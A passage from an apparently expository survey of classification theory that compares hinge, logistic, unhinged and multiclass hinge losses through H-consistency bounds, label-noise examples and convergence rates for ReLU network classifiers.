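R(h) - R*(H) + (0-1 gap) ≤ (hinge risk of h) - (lowest hinge risk in H) + (hinge gap).

For the minimiser f(x) = -x, the left side is 0.80 + 0.10 and the right side is 0 + 0.945. The inequality holds but allows an excess error of up to 0.845, so it is almost uninformative about this classifier. Training can't reduce the gap, because it depends only on the loss, the class and the data distribution. Zhong acknowledges that no one can estimate the gap in practice either.

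*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) shows that the gap disappears when H contains all functions. The theorem then reduces to the ordinary bound on excess error. For a restricted class, the gap is at most the approximation error, which is the lowest risk in H minus the lowest risk over all functions. Mohri and Zhong describe the gap as generally the finer measure.

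### The bound for a ReLU network

Zhong works out the bound for networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ uⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + b),

where the inputs x have length at most 1. Three constants limit the weights:

- Λ bounds the sum of the absolute output weights |uⱼ|.
- B bounds the size of the bias b.
- W bounds the length of each vector wⱼ.

At an input x, these networks can produce any score between -Λ(W‖x‖ + B) and Λ(W‖x‖ + B). The range is narrowest at the origin, where it runs from -ΛB to ΛB.

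Suppose ΛB = 0.2. At the origin, the best available score has size 0.2, so the lowest expected hinge loss is 1 - 0.2|2η - 1|. A score with the wrong sign still costs at least 1, so it adds θ = |2η - 1| to the error but may add only 0.2θ to the hinge loss. In general, the function that takes the place of the ψ-transform is

min(ΛB, 1)θ,

and Zhong proves that no larger function would work for all distributions.

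If ΛB is at least 1, this equals θ, as it did for unrestricted functions. The hinge gap then equals the full approximation error, and the bound reduces to Zhang's inequality. Networks easily meet this condition, for example with Λ = 2 and B = 0.5, so for most networks the new theory adds nothing to the classical guarantee for the hinge loss.

If ΛB is below 1, the H-consistency bound multiplies the hinge terms by 1/(ΛB), which is 5 in the example. But it also takes into account that these networks can't reach a low hinge loss. Suppose every input is the origin, the label is always +1, and the network outputs the largest possible score, 0.2. Its hinge loss is 0.8, so Zhang's inequality allows an error of up to 80%. The lowest hinge loss in the class is also 0.8, so the H-consistency bound gives an excess error of 5 × 0 = 0, which is correct. If the score is 0.1 instead, Zhang's inequality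 allows an error of up to 90%, and the H-consistency bound allows an excess error of up to 50%.

The factor of 5 is a worst case that occurs only near the origin. For inputs of length exactly 1, scores can reach Λ(W + B), and the factor is 1 whenever Λ(W + B) is at least 1. The theorem covers only networks with a single hidden layer, though Zhong expects the proof technique to carry over to deeper ones.

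### What a margin can guarantee

The four-point example depends on the inner points being very close to the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues show that the hinge loss does better when some member of the class classifies most inputs correctly with a score margin of at least 1. If this member's margin is below 1 on a share ν of inputs, and all scores in the class lie between -K and K, then the minimiser of the hinge loss has an error rate of at most (K + 1)ν.

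The good member has a hinge loss of 0 on all inputs except a share ν of them, where its loss is at most K + 1. Its expected hinge loss is therefore at most (K + 1)ν. The minimiser's expected hinge loss is no higher than this, and its error rate is no higher than its expected hinge loss, so its error rate is also at most (K + 1)ν.

If K = 10 and ν = 0.5%, the error rate is at most 5.5%. In the four-point example, K is 20 and ν is 10%, so the bound is 210%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. For linear scores with inputs of length at most 1, K corresponds to a limit on the length of w, and a point must be at least 1/K from the boundary to have a score margin of 1.

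Ben-David and colleagues prove that for linear scores, no convex loss can guarantee an error below the smaller of ν(K + 1)/2 and 1/2. The hinge loss's guarantee is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee of this type.

The squared hinge loss has a worse guarantee because a point with a score margin of -K contributes (K + 1)² to the loss. Ben-David and colleagues show that its minimiser can have an error rate of ν(K - 1)²/128, up to 1/8. For K = 200 and ν = 0.04%, minimising the hinge loss guarantees an error of at most 8.0%, while minimising the squared hinge loss can give an error of 12.4%. Below about K = 131, the lower bound for the squared hinge loss is smaller than the upper bound for the hinge loss, so the two bounds don't establish a difference.

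For the exponential loss, exp(-m), the possible error grows exponentially with K. The lower bounds for the logistic and hinge losses grow only linearly, so this analysis gives little reason to prefer the hinge loss to cross-entropy.

Ben-David and colleagues argue that when the number of dimensions is large compared with the sample, the squared loss doesn't make up for its worse guarantee by needing fewer training examples, even though it is smooth. Its sampling error is then at least of order K²/n for n examples, and the hinge loss has a sampling term of the same order. In low dimensions the squared loss may need far fewer examples, so the comparison is less clear.

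The guarantee of (K + 1)ν also applies to neural networks, since the proof never uses linearity. It holds for any network whose hinge risk is no higher than that of the good member, even if the network is not the exact minimiser. Finding weights that meet this condition is difficult because the training problem for a network is no longer convex.

Some of the loss in accuracy may be unavoidable for any algorithm that runs efficiently. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2000 theorem by Ben-David and Simon that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear classifier about as accurate as the best margin error allows. They also cite an algorithm by Long and Servedio that improves on convex losses by only a logarithmic factor and returns a classifier that isn't linear.

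### Label noise and the unhinged loss

Wrong labels in the training data can cause a similar failure. In the simplest model, each label flips independently with the same probability p < 1/2. If f can be any function of the input, the flips do no harm with unlimited data. They change η to (1 - p)η + p(1 - η), which is on the same side of 1/2 as η, so the Bayes classifier stays the same.

In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) recount their 2010 theorem about convex losses that are smooth, never increase, slope downwards at 0 and approach 0 for large score margins. For every such loss and every rate of label flipping between 0 and 1/2, they constructed data that a linear classifier separates perfectly, with a margin. Yet minimising the loss on the noisy labels gives a linear classifier that is wrong on half of the clean data.

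The logistic loss meets the conditions of the theorem, but the hinge loss doesn't, because it has a corner. That doesn't make the hinge loss safe. Consider the following data, which Long and Servedio use for a different purpose (with their margin parameter set to 0.05):

| Input | Label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 25% |
| (0.05, 0.999) | +1 | 25% |
| (0.05, -0.1) | +1 | 50% |

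The score is v·x, with no constant term. All the labels are +1, but replacing some inputs x with -x and labelling them -1 would not change the calculation.

With clean labels, v = (20, 0) gives score margins of 20, 1 and 1, so the hinge loss is 0 and every prediction is right. When 10% of the labels are flipped, the flipped copies of (1, 0) have a score margin of -20 and a hinge loss of 21 each, and the classifier's average loss rises to 0.675. The minimiser is now v ≈ (1, 0.951), with an average loss of 0.618. Its score margins on the clean data are 1, 1 and -0.045, so it misclassifies the third input, which makes up half of the data.

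This class contains the Bayes classifier, since v = (20, 0) has the right sign at every input, with or without noise. But it doesn't contain the ideal hinge score, which would be exactly 1 at all three inputs once the labels are noisy. Containing a classifier with the right predictions is therefore not enough for the calibration argument to apply to a restricted class. Zhang's inequality still holds. With a Bayes risk of 0.10, it bounds the error on the noisy labels at 0.618 - 0.10 = 51.8%, and the actual error is 50%.

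Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2015, the unhinged loss 1 - m, which is the hinge loss without the flat part. It can take negative values, so the theorem of 2010 doesn't cover it. If labels flip with probability p, the expected loss becomes

(1 - p)(1 - m) + p(1 + m) = 1 - (1 - 2p)m.

The noise only shrinks the coefficient of m, so it doesn't change which classifier has the lowest loss, provided that the length of v has a fixed limit. Without that limit, the loss can decrease without bound. Van Rooyen and colleagues also proved that, among convex losses meeting mild conditions, only the unhinged loss is noise-robust in a certain strong sense.

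But a robust classifier can still be inaccurate. Long and Servedio show that the unhinged loss fails on the three-point data even without noise. The minimiser points in the direction of the average of yx, which is (0.288, 0.200) here. The score at the third input is slightly negative, so half of the predictions are wrong.

| Training labels | Hinge loss, error on clean data | Unhinged loss, error on clean data |
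|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 50% |
| 10% flipped | 50% | 50% |

Increasing the score margin on a correctly classified example lowers the unhinged loss as much as reducing the error on a misclassified one by the same amount. The first two inputs are far from the origin, so raising their scores lowers the loss more than getting the third input right. The flat part of the hinge loss prevents this when the labels are clean.

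Long and Servedio note that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data. They find this unsurprising because, for linear scores, using the loss closely resembles naive Bayes classification, an old method that models each class as a round cloud of points.

The hinge and unhinged losses are identical for score margins up to 1. If a network's output always stays between -1 and 1, for example because its last step is a tanh function, training it on either loss is equivalent. The minimiser is then unaffected by random label flips. If the network is also flexible enough to output values close to the Bayes classifier's labels of 1 and -1, the minimiser is also accurate.

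### Hinge losses for more than two classes

With c classes, a network usually outputs one score per class, v₁ to v_c, and predicts the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class and i is another class, the difference v_y - vᵢ takes the place of the score margin, and max(0, 1 - (v_y - vᵢ)) is the hinge loss for that pair. There are two common ways to combine the pairs:

- The Crammer-Singer loss is the largest of these terms over all wrong classes i.
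- The Weston-Watkins loss is their sum.

With two classes there is only one pair, and both are the ordinary hinge loss with f = v₁ - v₂.

Suppose that at some input the three classes have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The best prediction is class 1, with an error of 0.60. The expected losses for some choices of scores are:

| Scores | Crammer-Singer | Weston-Watkins |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), all tied | 1.00 | 2.00 |
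| (1, 0, 0), class 1 on top | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| (1, 1, 0), classes 1 and 2 tied on top | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| (2, 1, 0), full ranking | 1.45 | 1.95 |

For example, with the scores (1, 1, 0), the Weston-Watkins loss is 1 if the label is class 1 or class 2. If the label is class 3, each of the other two classes contributes 2, so the loss is 4. The expected loss is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75.

When every class has probability below 1/2, the expected Crammer-Singer loss is lowest when all scores tie. If the highest-scoring class leads the runner-up by d, the loss is at least 1 - d when that class is correct and at least 1 + d otherwise. If that class has probability q, the expected loss is therefore at least 1 + (1 - 2q)d. Since q is below 1/2, any lead raises the expected loss above 1, which is its value when all scores tie.

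The Weston-Watkins loss is lowest when classes 1 and 2 tie above class 3. Class 1 is not ranked alone at the top in either optimum. A network that gives class 2 a tiny lead over class 1 can have a Weston-Watkins loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, but its error would be 0.65 instead of 0.60.

*Multi-Class H-Consistency Bounds* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory of restricted hypothesis classes to multi-class classification. Zhong's thesis proves that, with three or more classes, any bound of the form "excess error ≤ F(excess surrogate risk)" must have F at least 1/2 everywhere for the Crammer-Singer loss and at least 1/6 everywhere for the Weston-Watkins loss. So even minimising the loss perfectly can't guarantee an excess error below these values.

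Simple examples reach both values. With class probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0, a tie of all three scores minimises the Crammer-Singer loss. A tiny increase in the score of class 3 then makes every prediction wrong, although the lowest possible error is 1/2. With probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, a tie of classes 1 and 2 is one of the minimisers of the Weston-Watkins loss, and a tiny increase in the score of class 2 raises the error from 1/2 to 2/3.

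### What the Weston-Watkins loss estimates

The Weston-Watkins loss has a sensible minimum, but for a different task. Wang and Scott (2020), in *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions*, identify the task as sorting the classes into ranked groups. An ordered partition is a list of groups S₁, S₂ and so on, with the most plausible classes in S₁. It must have at least two groups, and together they contain every class once. For two groups, the expected ordered partition loss is

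|S₁| - 1 + c · P(the correct class is not in S₁),

where |S₁| is the number of classes in the top group. The top group works like a shortlist. Adding a class makes the list longer, which costs 1, but it saves c times the probability of that class. With only two groups, the best shortlist therefore contains the classes with a probability above 1/c. In the example, both 0.40 and 0.35 are above 1/3 and 0.25 is not, so the shortlist is {1, 2} and the loss is 2 - 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75.

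With more groups, the loss adds a similar penalty for each j where the correct class isn't in the first j groups. That penalty is the number of classes in the first j + 1 groups. The full ranking 1, 2, 3 has an expected loss of 2 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.95, as in the table.

To connect this with the hinge loss, Wang and Scott give every class in S₁ a score of 0, every class in S₂ a score of -1, and so on. They prove that the Weston-Watkins loss of these scores equals the ordered partition loss, and that some score vector of this kind always minimises the expected Weston-Watkins loss. The minimisation is a linear program whose structure ensures a whole-number solution. They also checked by computer search that for three to seven classes, every ordered partition (12 for three classes, 47,292 for seven) is the unique best answer for some class probabilities.

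*An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2022) shows that every polyhedral loss is consistent for some task with finitely many possible answers, though it may not be the task the designer intended. For the two-class hinge loss, the task is ordinary classification, with a loss of 2 for each mistake.

Wang and Scott cite a proof by Ramaswamy and colleagues that the Crammer-Singer loss is consistent for a different task, classification with the option to abstain, when the penalty for abstaining is half the penalty for a mistake. In the example, the best guess has an expected penalty of 0.60 and abstaining has a penalty of 0.50, so the right answer is to abstain, and the tie of all three scores represents abstaining.

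### When the problem disappears

If one class has a probability above 1/2, minimizing either the Weston-Watkins or the Crammer-Singer loss gives that class the highest score. Wang and Scott prove this for the Weston-Watkins loss and credit Zhang with the result for the Crammer-Singer loss. Many image collections probably meet the condition at most inputs, because people rarely disagree about what a picture shows. But in next-word prediction, often no word has a probability above 1/2.

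The Weston-Watkins loss can also pick the right class without a majority. Wang and Scott prove that it does so whenever one class has a probability above 1/c and the others are equally likely. Suppose random errors replace 80% of the labels in a ten-class problem, spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The correct class then has a probability of 0.20, and each wrong class has about 0.09. Minimizing the Weston-Watkins loss still picks the correct class, while minimizing the Crammer-Singer loss gives a tie. For three classes with any probabilities, Wang and Scott's formula implies that the Weston-Watkins loss ties the two most probable classes only when the first has a probability below 1/2 and the second has one above 1/3.

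Minimizing the expected hinge loss of Lee, Lin and Wahba (2004) gives the most probable class the highest score, whatever the probabilities are. This loss requires the scores to sum to zero and, for a correct class y, adds up max(0, 1 + vᵢ) over the wrong classes i. A wrong class therefore adds no loss only if its score is -1 or lower, regardless of the other scores. In the example, the optimal scores are (2, -1, -1), with an expected loss of 3 × 0.60 = 1.80. Putting class 2 on top with scores (-1, 2, -1) gives 1.95, and a tie of classes 1 and 2 at (0.5, 0.5, -1) gives 1.875. For c classes, the lowest expected loss is c times the lowest error, just as it is twice the lowest error for two classes.

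Squaring each term of the Weston-Watkins loss also restores consistency. Zhong proves an H-consistency bound with a square root for this version, for classes of networks that can produce any score. Multiclass cross-entropy has a bound of the same kind, and its optimal scores in the example give class 1 the highest score.

Consistency doesn't determine which loss is best for a restricted class, however. Suppose the inputs are -1, 0 and 1, labelled 1, 2 and 3, and each score is linear in x. The scores (-2x, 1, 2x) classify all three inputs correctly with a margin of 1, so the Crammer-Singer and Weston-Watkins losses both reach 0 with no errors. The Lee-Lin-Wahba loss reaches 0 only if v₂, the score for class 2, is at most -1 at both ends and high in the middle, which is impossible for a linear function. Raising v₂ everywhere by a small amount reduces the loss at the middle input by that amount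 but increases it by twice as much across the two ends. At the minimum, v₂ is -1 at the middle input and another class scores higher there, so a third of the predictions are wrong.

Mao (2024) credits Long and Servedio with pointing out this kind of reversal in 2013. They found cases where minimising a consistent loss leaves a constant error, while minimising an inconsistent one brings the error towards zero. Wang and Scott summarise experiments by Doğan and colleagues on multiclass support vector machines that fit the same pattern. The Lee-Lin-Wahba machine failed on low-dimensional data even without label noise, and the Weston-Watkins machine performed best overall of the nine compared. A network with enough hidden neurons can raise v₂ in the middle alone, and training it with the Lee-Lin-Wahba loss then classifies all three inputs correctly.

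## How fast deep ReLU classifiers approach the lowest possible error

With a finite number n of training examples, even a well-chosen loss leaves some excess error. Convergence-rate theorems bound how quickly this excess shrinks as n grows. In most of them, the bound on the expected excess error is a constant times n^(-r), often multiplied by powers of log n. Ignoring the log factors, halving the bound takes twice as many examples if r = 1, four times as many if r = 1/2, 16 times if r = 1/4 and 64 times if r = 1/6.

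*Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification* (Kim, Ohn and Kim, 2019) proved three convergence-rate theorems for ReLU networks trained on the hinge loss. The proofs follow a common pattern, which later work has also used.

### Approximation error and estimation error

The theorems are about an empirical risk minimiser, the network in a given class with the lowest average hinge loss on the training data. The class limits the depth, width, number of nonzero weights and size of the weights. In Kim and colleagues' hinge theorems, the scores must also stay between -1 and 1.

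The excess hinge risk of this network has two parts. The approximation error is the excess hinge risk of the best network in the class. The estimation error arises because training picks a network using n examples instead of the whole distribution. A larger class lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, so the proof uses a class size that balances them.

To see how large the estimation error is, suppose the class contains W noticeably different networks. For each one, take the difference between its loss and the Bayes classifier's loss on a random example, and let v be the variance of that difference. The average over n examples typically differs from its expected value by about √(v/n). Among W networks, the largest deviation is about √(v log W / n), and training may pick the network whose average falls furthest below its expected value. For ReLU networks, log W is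 roughly the number of nonzero weights, apart from factors for the depth and some logarithms. With 1,000 nonzero weights, a million examples and a variance of about 1, the estimation error is about √0.001, or 0.032.

For a network close to the Bayes classifier, though, the variance should be much smaller than 1, because the two losses rarely differ. How much smaller depends on how ambiguous the data are.

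### How the noise condition helps

The noise condition, which Kim and colleagues assume throughout, requires that

P(|2η(X) - 1| < t) ≤ C t^s

for small t, where C is a constant and s is the noise exponent. Suppose x is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1. If η(x) = x, the share of inputs with |2η - 1| < t is exactly t, so s = 1. If η crosses 1/2 more gently, as 1/2 + 4(x - 1/2)³ does, the share is t^(1/3) and s is only 1/3. If η jumps over the values around 1/2, s is infinite. Every distribution satisfies the condition with s = 0.

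For scores between -1 and 1, a short calculation connects s to the variance. Let C*(x) be the Bayes classifier's label. The two losses on an example differ by |f(x) - C*(x)|, while the excess hinge risk is the average of |f - C*| · |2η - 1|. So the excess risk could be small although f and C* differ a lot, but only where η is near 1/2. Split the inputs at |2η - 1| = t. The ambiguous ones contribute at most 2C t^s to the average of |f - C*|, because the difference never exceeds 2. The others contribute at most the excess risk divided by t. Choosing t to balance the two terms gives

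average of |f - C*| ≤ constant × (excess hinge risk)^(s/(s+1)),

and the variance is at most twice this average. With s = 1, C = 1 and an excess risk of 0.0001, taking t = 0.01 bounds the average difference by 0.03 and the variance by 0.06.

Putting this variance into the estimate √(v log W / n) and solving for the error gives (log W / n)^((s+1)/(s+2)). In the example with 1,000 weights and a million examples, the estimation error is 0.032 for s = 0, 0.010 for s = 1 and 0.001 for s = ∞.

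This bounds only the hinge risk, but Zhang's 2004 inequality converts it into a bound on the classification error with the same exponent.

### Rates when the class probability is smooth

The approximation error depends on how complicated the data are, and the most common way to limit this complexity is to assume that η is Hölder smooth, with smoothness level β. For β = 1, η changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. For β = 2, the first derivatives of η have this property, and larger values of β restrict higher derivatives. For β below 1, η can be rougher, changing by up to a constant times the distance to the power β.

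A ReLU network can approximate such a function of d variables to within ξ using about ξ^(-d/β) nonzero weights, ignoring logarithms. With β = 2 and d = 4, an error of 0.1 requires about 100 weights and an error of 0.01 about 10,000. With d = 40, even an error of 0.1 requires about 10^20 weights.

Kim and colleagues turn this approximation of η into a classifier by adding a steep ramp as the last layer. The ramp outputs -1 when the approximation is below 1/2 and 1 once it is slightly above 1/2. The resulting network agrees exactly with the Bayes classifier wherever |2η - 1| exceeds 4ξ. At the remaining inputs, a mistake adds at most 4ξ to the error, and the noise condition limits how likely these inputs are. The approximation error is therefore of order ξ^(s+1).

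Balancing the two errors gives the rate

n^(-β(s+1)/(β(s+2)+d)),

with n replaced by n/(log n)³ in the exact statement. (One line of the published proof has d/β in an exponent where d/((s+1)β) is needed, but the theorem is correct as stated.)

For β = 2, d = 4 and s = 0, the exponent is 2/8 = 1/4. With n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the balance looks like this:

| Accuracy ξ | Nonzero weights | Approximation error | Estimation error |
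|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.032 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The middle row is the best compromise, with an error of n^(-1/4), or 0.032. If s = 1, the error falls to n^(-2/5), or about 0.004, and the best network has only about 250 nonzero weights.

This rate is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no method, neural or otherwise, has a better exponent on the hardest distribution that meets the assumptions. Kim and colleagues take the matching lower bound from Audibert and Tsybakov (2007).

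But large values of s are hard to combine with a smooth η. If β is at least 1, η changes gradually, so inputs close to the decision boundary have η near 1/2. If inputs are reasonably common there, the share with |2η - 1| < t is at least proportional to t, so s can't exceed 1. A larger s requires the data to thin out around the boundary. An infinite s leaves an empty gap between the classes, where η can cross 1/2.

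### Smooth boundaries and the space around them

Kim and colleagues' other two theorems allow η to be rough or to jump, and instead assume that the boundary between the classes is smooth. The region with label +1 consists of a limited number of pieces, and each side of a piece is the graph of a Hölder smooth function of the other d - 1 coordinates. If α is the smoothness of the sides, the exponent is

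α(s+1) / (α(s+2) + (d-1)(s+1)).

This one is not optimal in general. A lower bound by Tsybakov has (d-1)s in place of (d-1)(s+1), and Tsybakov and van de Geer found a method that reaches it. For α = 2 and d = 4, the exponents compare as follows:

| Noise exponent s | Hinge-trained network | Best possible method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/7 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| ∞ | 2/5 | 2/5 |

Kim and colleagues don't know whether the gap comes from the hinge loss or from the proof. The proof bounds the approximation error by the average of |f - C*|, without the factor |2η - 1|, so it gives full weight to a network's disagreement with the Bayes classifier even where the two labels are almost equally likely.

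The third theorem adds the boundary margin condition, in the form

P(distance from X to the boundary ≤ ε) ≤ C ε^γ,

where γ is at least 1. A network can equal the Bayes classifier exactly outside a strip of width ξ around the boundary, and the condition makes the probability of that strip at most Cξ^γ. With a large γ, a coarse copy of the boundary is therefore good enough. The exponent becomes

α(s+1) / (α(s+2) + (d-1)(s+1)/γ).

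For α = 2, d = 4 and s = 1, this is 1/3 at γ = 1, 1/2 at γ = 3 and 2/3 at γ = ∞. At γ = ∞ it equals (s+1)/(s+2), which depends on neither the dimension nor the smoothness.

Kim and colleagues blended five randomly chosen pairs of cat and dog pictures from CIFAR-10 to argue that images satisfy the condition with a large γ. Blends with between 30% and 70% dog look unrealistic, which suggests that few real pictures lie near the boundary. That inference is reasonable, but blending tests only one direction away from each picture, and the experiment doesn't measure γ.

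Other assumptions about the boundary also give rates that don't worsen with dimension. In *Sharp Rate of Convergence for Deep Neural Network Classifiers under the Teacher-Student Setting*, Hu, Shang and Cheng assume that the Bayes classifier is itself a ReLU network, the "teacher". A "student" network trained on the hinge loss then has an excess error of order n^(-2/3) up to logarithms, which improves to 1/n when the classes are separable. García and Petersen (December 2024) describe the boundary by Barron functions, whose Fourier transforms are small at high frequencies. Under a strong boundary margin condition, they obtain rates close to 1/n using networks with three hidden layers.

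### Compositional structure and the input dimension

A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has d = 784. With β = 2 and s = 0, the exponent r for a smooth η is 2/788, so a million examples reduce n^(-r) only to 0.97. Since this rate is optimal for general smooth functions, a faster one requires a stronger assumption about the data.

Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2024), in *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss*, proposed that η is the result of a chain of simple steps. Each step computes several numbers, and each number is either a Hölder smooth function of at most d* numbers from the previous step or the maximum of some of the previous step's numbers. Their example is deciding whether a picture contains a cat, which one can do by examining each part of the picture separately and taking the maximum of the answers.

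Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, then found the best possible rate for the classification error under this assumption, and proved that hinge-trained ReLU networks reach it up to logarithms. If β is at least 1, the exponent is

β(s+1) / (β(s+2) + d*),

which is Kim and colleagues' formula with d* in place of d. If the 784-pixel problem breaks down into functions of four variables with β = 2, the exponent at s = 0 is 1/4 instead of 2/788.

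For β below 1, an error of ξ in one step of the chain can become a larger error of ξ^β in the next. With q further steps after the first, the effective smoothness β·β^q replaces β in the formula. For β = 1/2 and q = 2, the effective smoothness is 1/8.

The 2025 paper also drops the requirement that scores stay between -1 and 1, which ordinary training doesn't enforce. For s = ∞, it improves the rate to (log n)/n, which is about 0.000014 for a million examples, using networks whose depth and width don't grow with n. The ramp construction explains why a fixed size can be enough. When |2η - 1| is never below some value τ, approximating η to within slightly less than τ/4 gives the Bayes classifier exactly. The approximation error is then zero, leaving only the estimation error.

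It is uncertain how many practical problems have such a structure with a small d*. Zhang and colleagues support the assumption by observing that many phenomena in natural science arise from local interactions at a sequence of increasing scales. That makes the assumption plausible for images, but none of these papers measures d* or β for an image collection.

### The corresponding rates for the logistic loss

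Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied networks that minimise the logistic loss exactly. The main difficulty is that the ideal score, the log-odds, is infinite where η is 0 or 1, so no network can approximate it everywhere. To get round this, they cut the log-odds off at a level that rises with n and built an efficient network for the logarithm near zero. For a Hölder smooth η, the excess logistic risk falls like n^(-β/(β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that no method has a better exponent for the logistic risk.

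They used the square-root inequality to convert the rate for the logistic risk into one for the classification error, which halves the exponent to β/(2β+2d). For β = 2 and d = 4, the exponent is 1/3 for the logistic risk and 1/6 for the error. Frongillo and Waggoner had expected a smooth loss to fall fast enough to compensate for the square root. Here it compensates only partly, because full compensation would require a logistic exponent of 1/2, twice the hinge loss's 1/4.

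A better inequality holds under the noise condition, and the exponent for the error becomes (s+1)β/((s+2)(β+d)). The table gives the results for β = 2, d = 4 and n = 1,000,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Noise exponent s | Hinge exponent | Hinge bound | Logistic exponent | Logistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.032 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 0.0040 | 2/9 | 0.046 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.000001 | 1/3 | 0.010 |

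To bring the bound down to 0.01 at s = 1, the hinge loss needs 100,000 examples and the logistic loss a billion.

These figures are useful only for comparing exponents. At n = 1,000,000, (log n)³ is about 2,600 and (log n)⁵ is about 500,000. Including these factors raises the bounds for s = 0 from 0.032 to 0.23 for the hinge loss and from 0.10 to 0.89 for the logistic loss. These values still leave out the unknown constants, so neither theorem guarantees anything useful about a network trained on a million examples.

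### Whether the logistic loss is really slower

The 2025 paper concludes from the bounds for s = 0 that logistic-trained networks are sub-optimal for classification. The bounds support only the weaker wording in its introduction, that these networks "may be suboptimal", because both are upper bounds, and a higher upper bound doesn't mean a higher error. Showing that the logistic loss is slower would require a lower bound proving that, on some family of distributions, the error of logistic-trained networks falls no faster than a rate with an exponent below 1/4.

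The lower bounds in the 2024 paper don't establish a difference in classification error between the hinge and logistic losses, because they concern the logistic risk. A network can have a high logistic risk and still classify as accurately as possible. Suppose the positive class has probability 0.9 at every input and the network's score corresponds to a probability of 0.6. Its excess logistic risk is 0.23, but its excess classification error is zero. The 2025 paper does give lower bounds for classification error, but they apply equally to all methods, so they don't establish a difference between the two losses either.

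Zhang and colleagues proved that combining a bound on the logistic risk with a square-root-type inequality can't give a faster rate. A proof that works directly with the classification error might still give one.

The exponent 1/6 may be too pessimistic, because it combines the worst case for the logistic risk with the worst case for the square-root inequality, and these seem quite different. The inequality is tight when η is close to 1/2. But the lower bound on the logistic risk already holds for distributions where η stays well away from 1/2 at almost every input, and for those distributions the excess error is at most a constant times the excess logistic risk. None of these papers shows that a single distribution can be bad in both ways.

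Better proofs have also improved the published exponent. The 2025 paper discusses an earlier analysis of convolutional networks trained on the logistic loss, under a similar compositional assumption with functions of four variables. For β = 2, that analysis gave an exponent of 1/8 for the classification error. It used only the range of the losses, not their variance, so it could not prove a rate better than 1/√n for the logistic risk. The 2024 method gives an exponent of 1/6 for fully connected networks under the corresponding assumption.

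For s = ∞, another theorem in the 2024 paper shows that the exponent 1/3 in the table is not the true one. If the boundary is piecewise smooth, η stays away from 1/2, and all inputs stay at least some fixed distance from the boundary, then logistic-trained networks have an excess error of order (log n)/n, the same as in the hinge theorem. When η is smooth with β = 2 and s = ∞, the inputs automatically stay at least a fixed distance from the boundary, so the exponent is 1 if the boundary is also piecewise smooth.

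The same theorem covers finite values of s and γ. Written with α for the smoothness of the boundary, its exponent is

αs / (α(s+2) + (d-1)(s+1)/γ).

The logistic exponent differs from the hinge exponent only in its numerator, which has s instead of s + 1. For α = 2, d = 4, γ = 3 and s = 1, the logistic exponent is 1/4 and the hinge exponent is 1/2. For s = 10, the logistic exponent is 10/11 of the hinge exponent. At s = 0, the logistic exponent is zero, so the theorem gives no rate.

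The proof for finite s limits the network's scores to an interval around zero that shrinks as n grows. On a short enough interval the logistic loss is almost linear, just as the hinge loss is linear for scores between -1 and 1, so the two losses rank networks in nearly the same way. The theorem is therefore less informative about ordinary training with cross-entropy, where scores can grow freely.

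Zhang and colleagues also give an intuitive argument for the hinge loss. Its ideal score is the Bayes classifier, whereas the logistic loss's is the log-odds. The Bayes classifier jumps at η = 1/2, and the noise condition makes it easier to learn by keeping η away from 1/2 for most inputs. The condition generally doesn't make the log-odds easier to learn, because they are well behaved at 1/2 and difficult near 0 and 1, so the lower bound for the logistic risk hardly improves under most versions of the condition.

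The argument is sound for the logistic risk, but a classifier that estimates η first can still converge quickly. Audibert and Tsybakov estimated η with local polynomials, predicted the label by comparing the estimate with 1/2, and obtained fast rates. These theorems leave open whether networks trained with the logistic loss can also achieve fast rates this way. Kim and colleagues only conjectured that the logistic loss gives a slower rate, for data where η is not extreme.

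### Labels that are almost certain

Kim and colleagues wanted to explain why cross-entropy works so well in practice, and their fourth theorem identifies data on which it is fast. It assumes the boundary margin condition and that nearly all inputs have η close to 0 or 1. The error then falls like n^(-κ), up to logarithms, where

κ = α / (α + (d-1)/γ).

This equals the hinge exponent for s = ∞. People recognise most photographs easily, so it seems reasonable that η is close to 0 or 1 for most of them.

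The theorem's requirement tightens as n grows, so it is much stricter than this description suggests. The log-odds must be above F or below -F for all but a fraction of about e^(-F) of inputs, where F = κ(log n - 3 log log n). If α = 2, d = 4 and γ = 3, then κ = 2/3. For n = 1,000,000, F is about 4, and η must be above 0.98 or below 0.02 for all but about 2% of inputs. For a billion examples, η must be within about 0.0004 of 0 or 1 for all but about 0.04% of inputs.

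No fixed distribution with any label noise can satisfy this condition for every n. As F increases, the share of inputs with log-odds beyond F cannot rise, yet the condition requires it to approach 1. This is possible only if the log-odds are infinite at almost every input, so that the input determines the label. The theorem can still apply at a fixed sample size if the labels are certain enough, but it covers growing samples from one distribution only when the data are noise-free.

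As evidence for the assumption, Kim and colleagues show that a logistic-trained network assigned probabilities very close to 0 or 1 to most CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs. But a network can assign such probabilities even when the labels are uncertain. Pictures labelled independently by several people would be better evidence. In the same paper's small experiment, the two losses gave almost the same accuracy, which is consistent with neither having a disadvantage on such images.

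### Exact minimisers and tuned architectures

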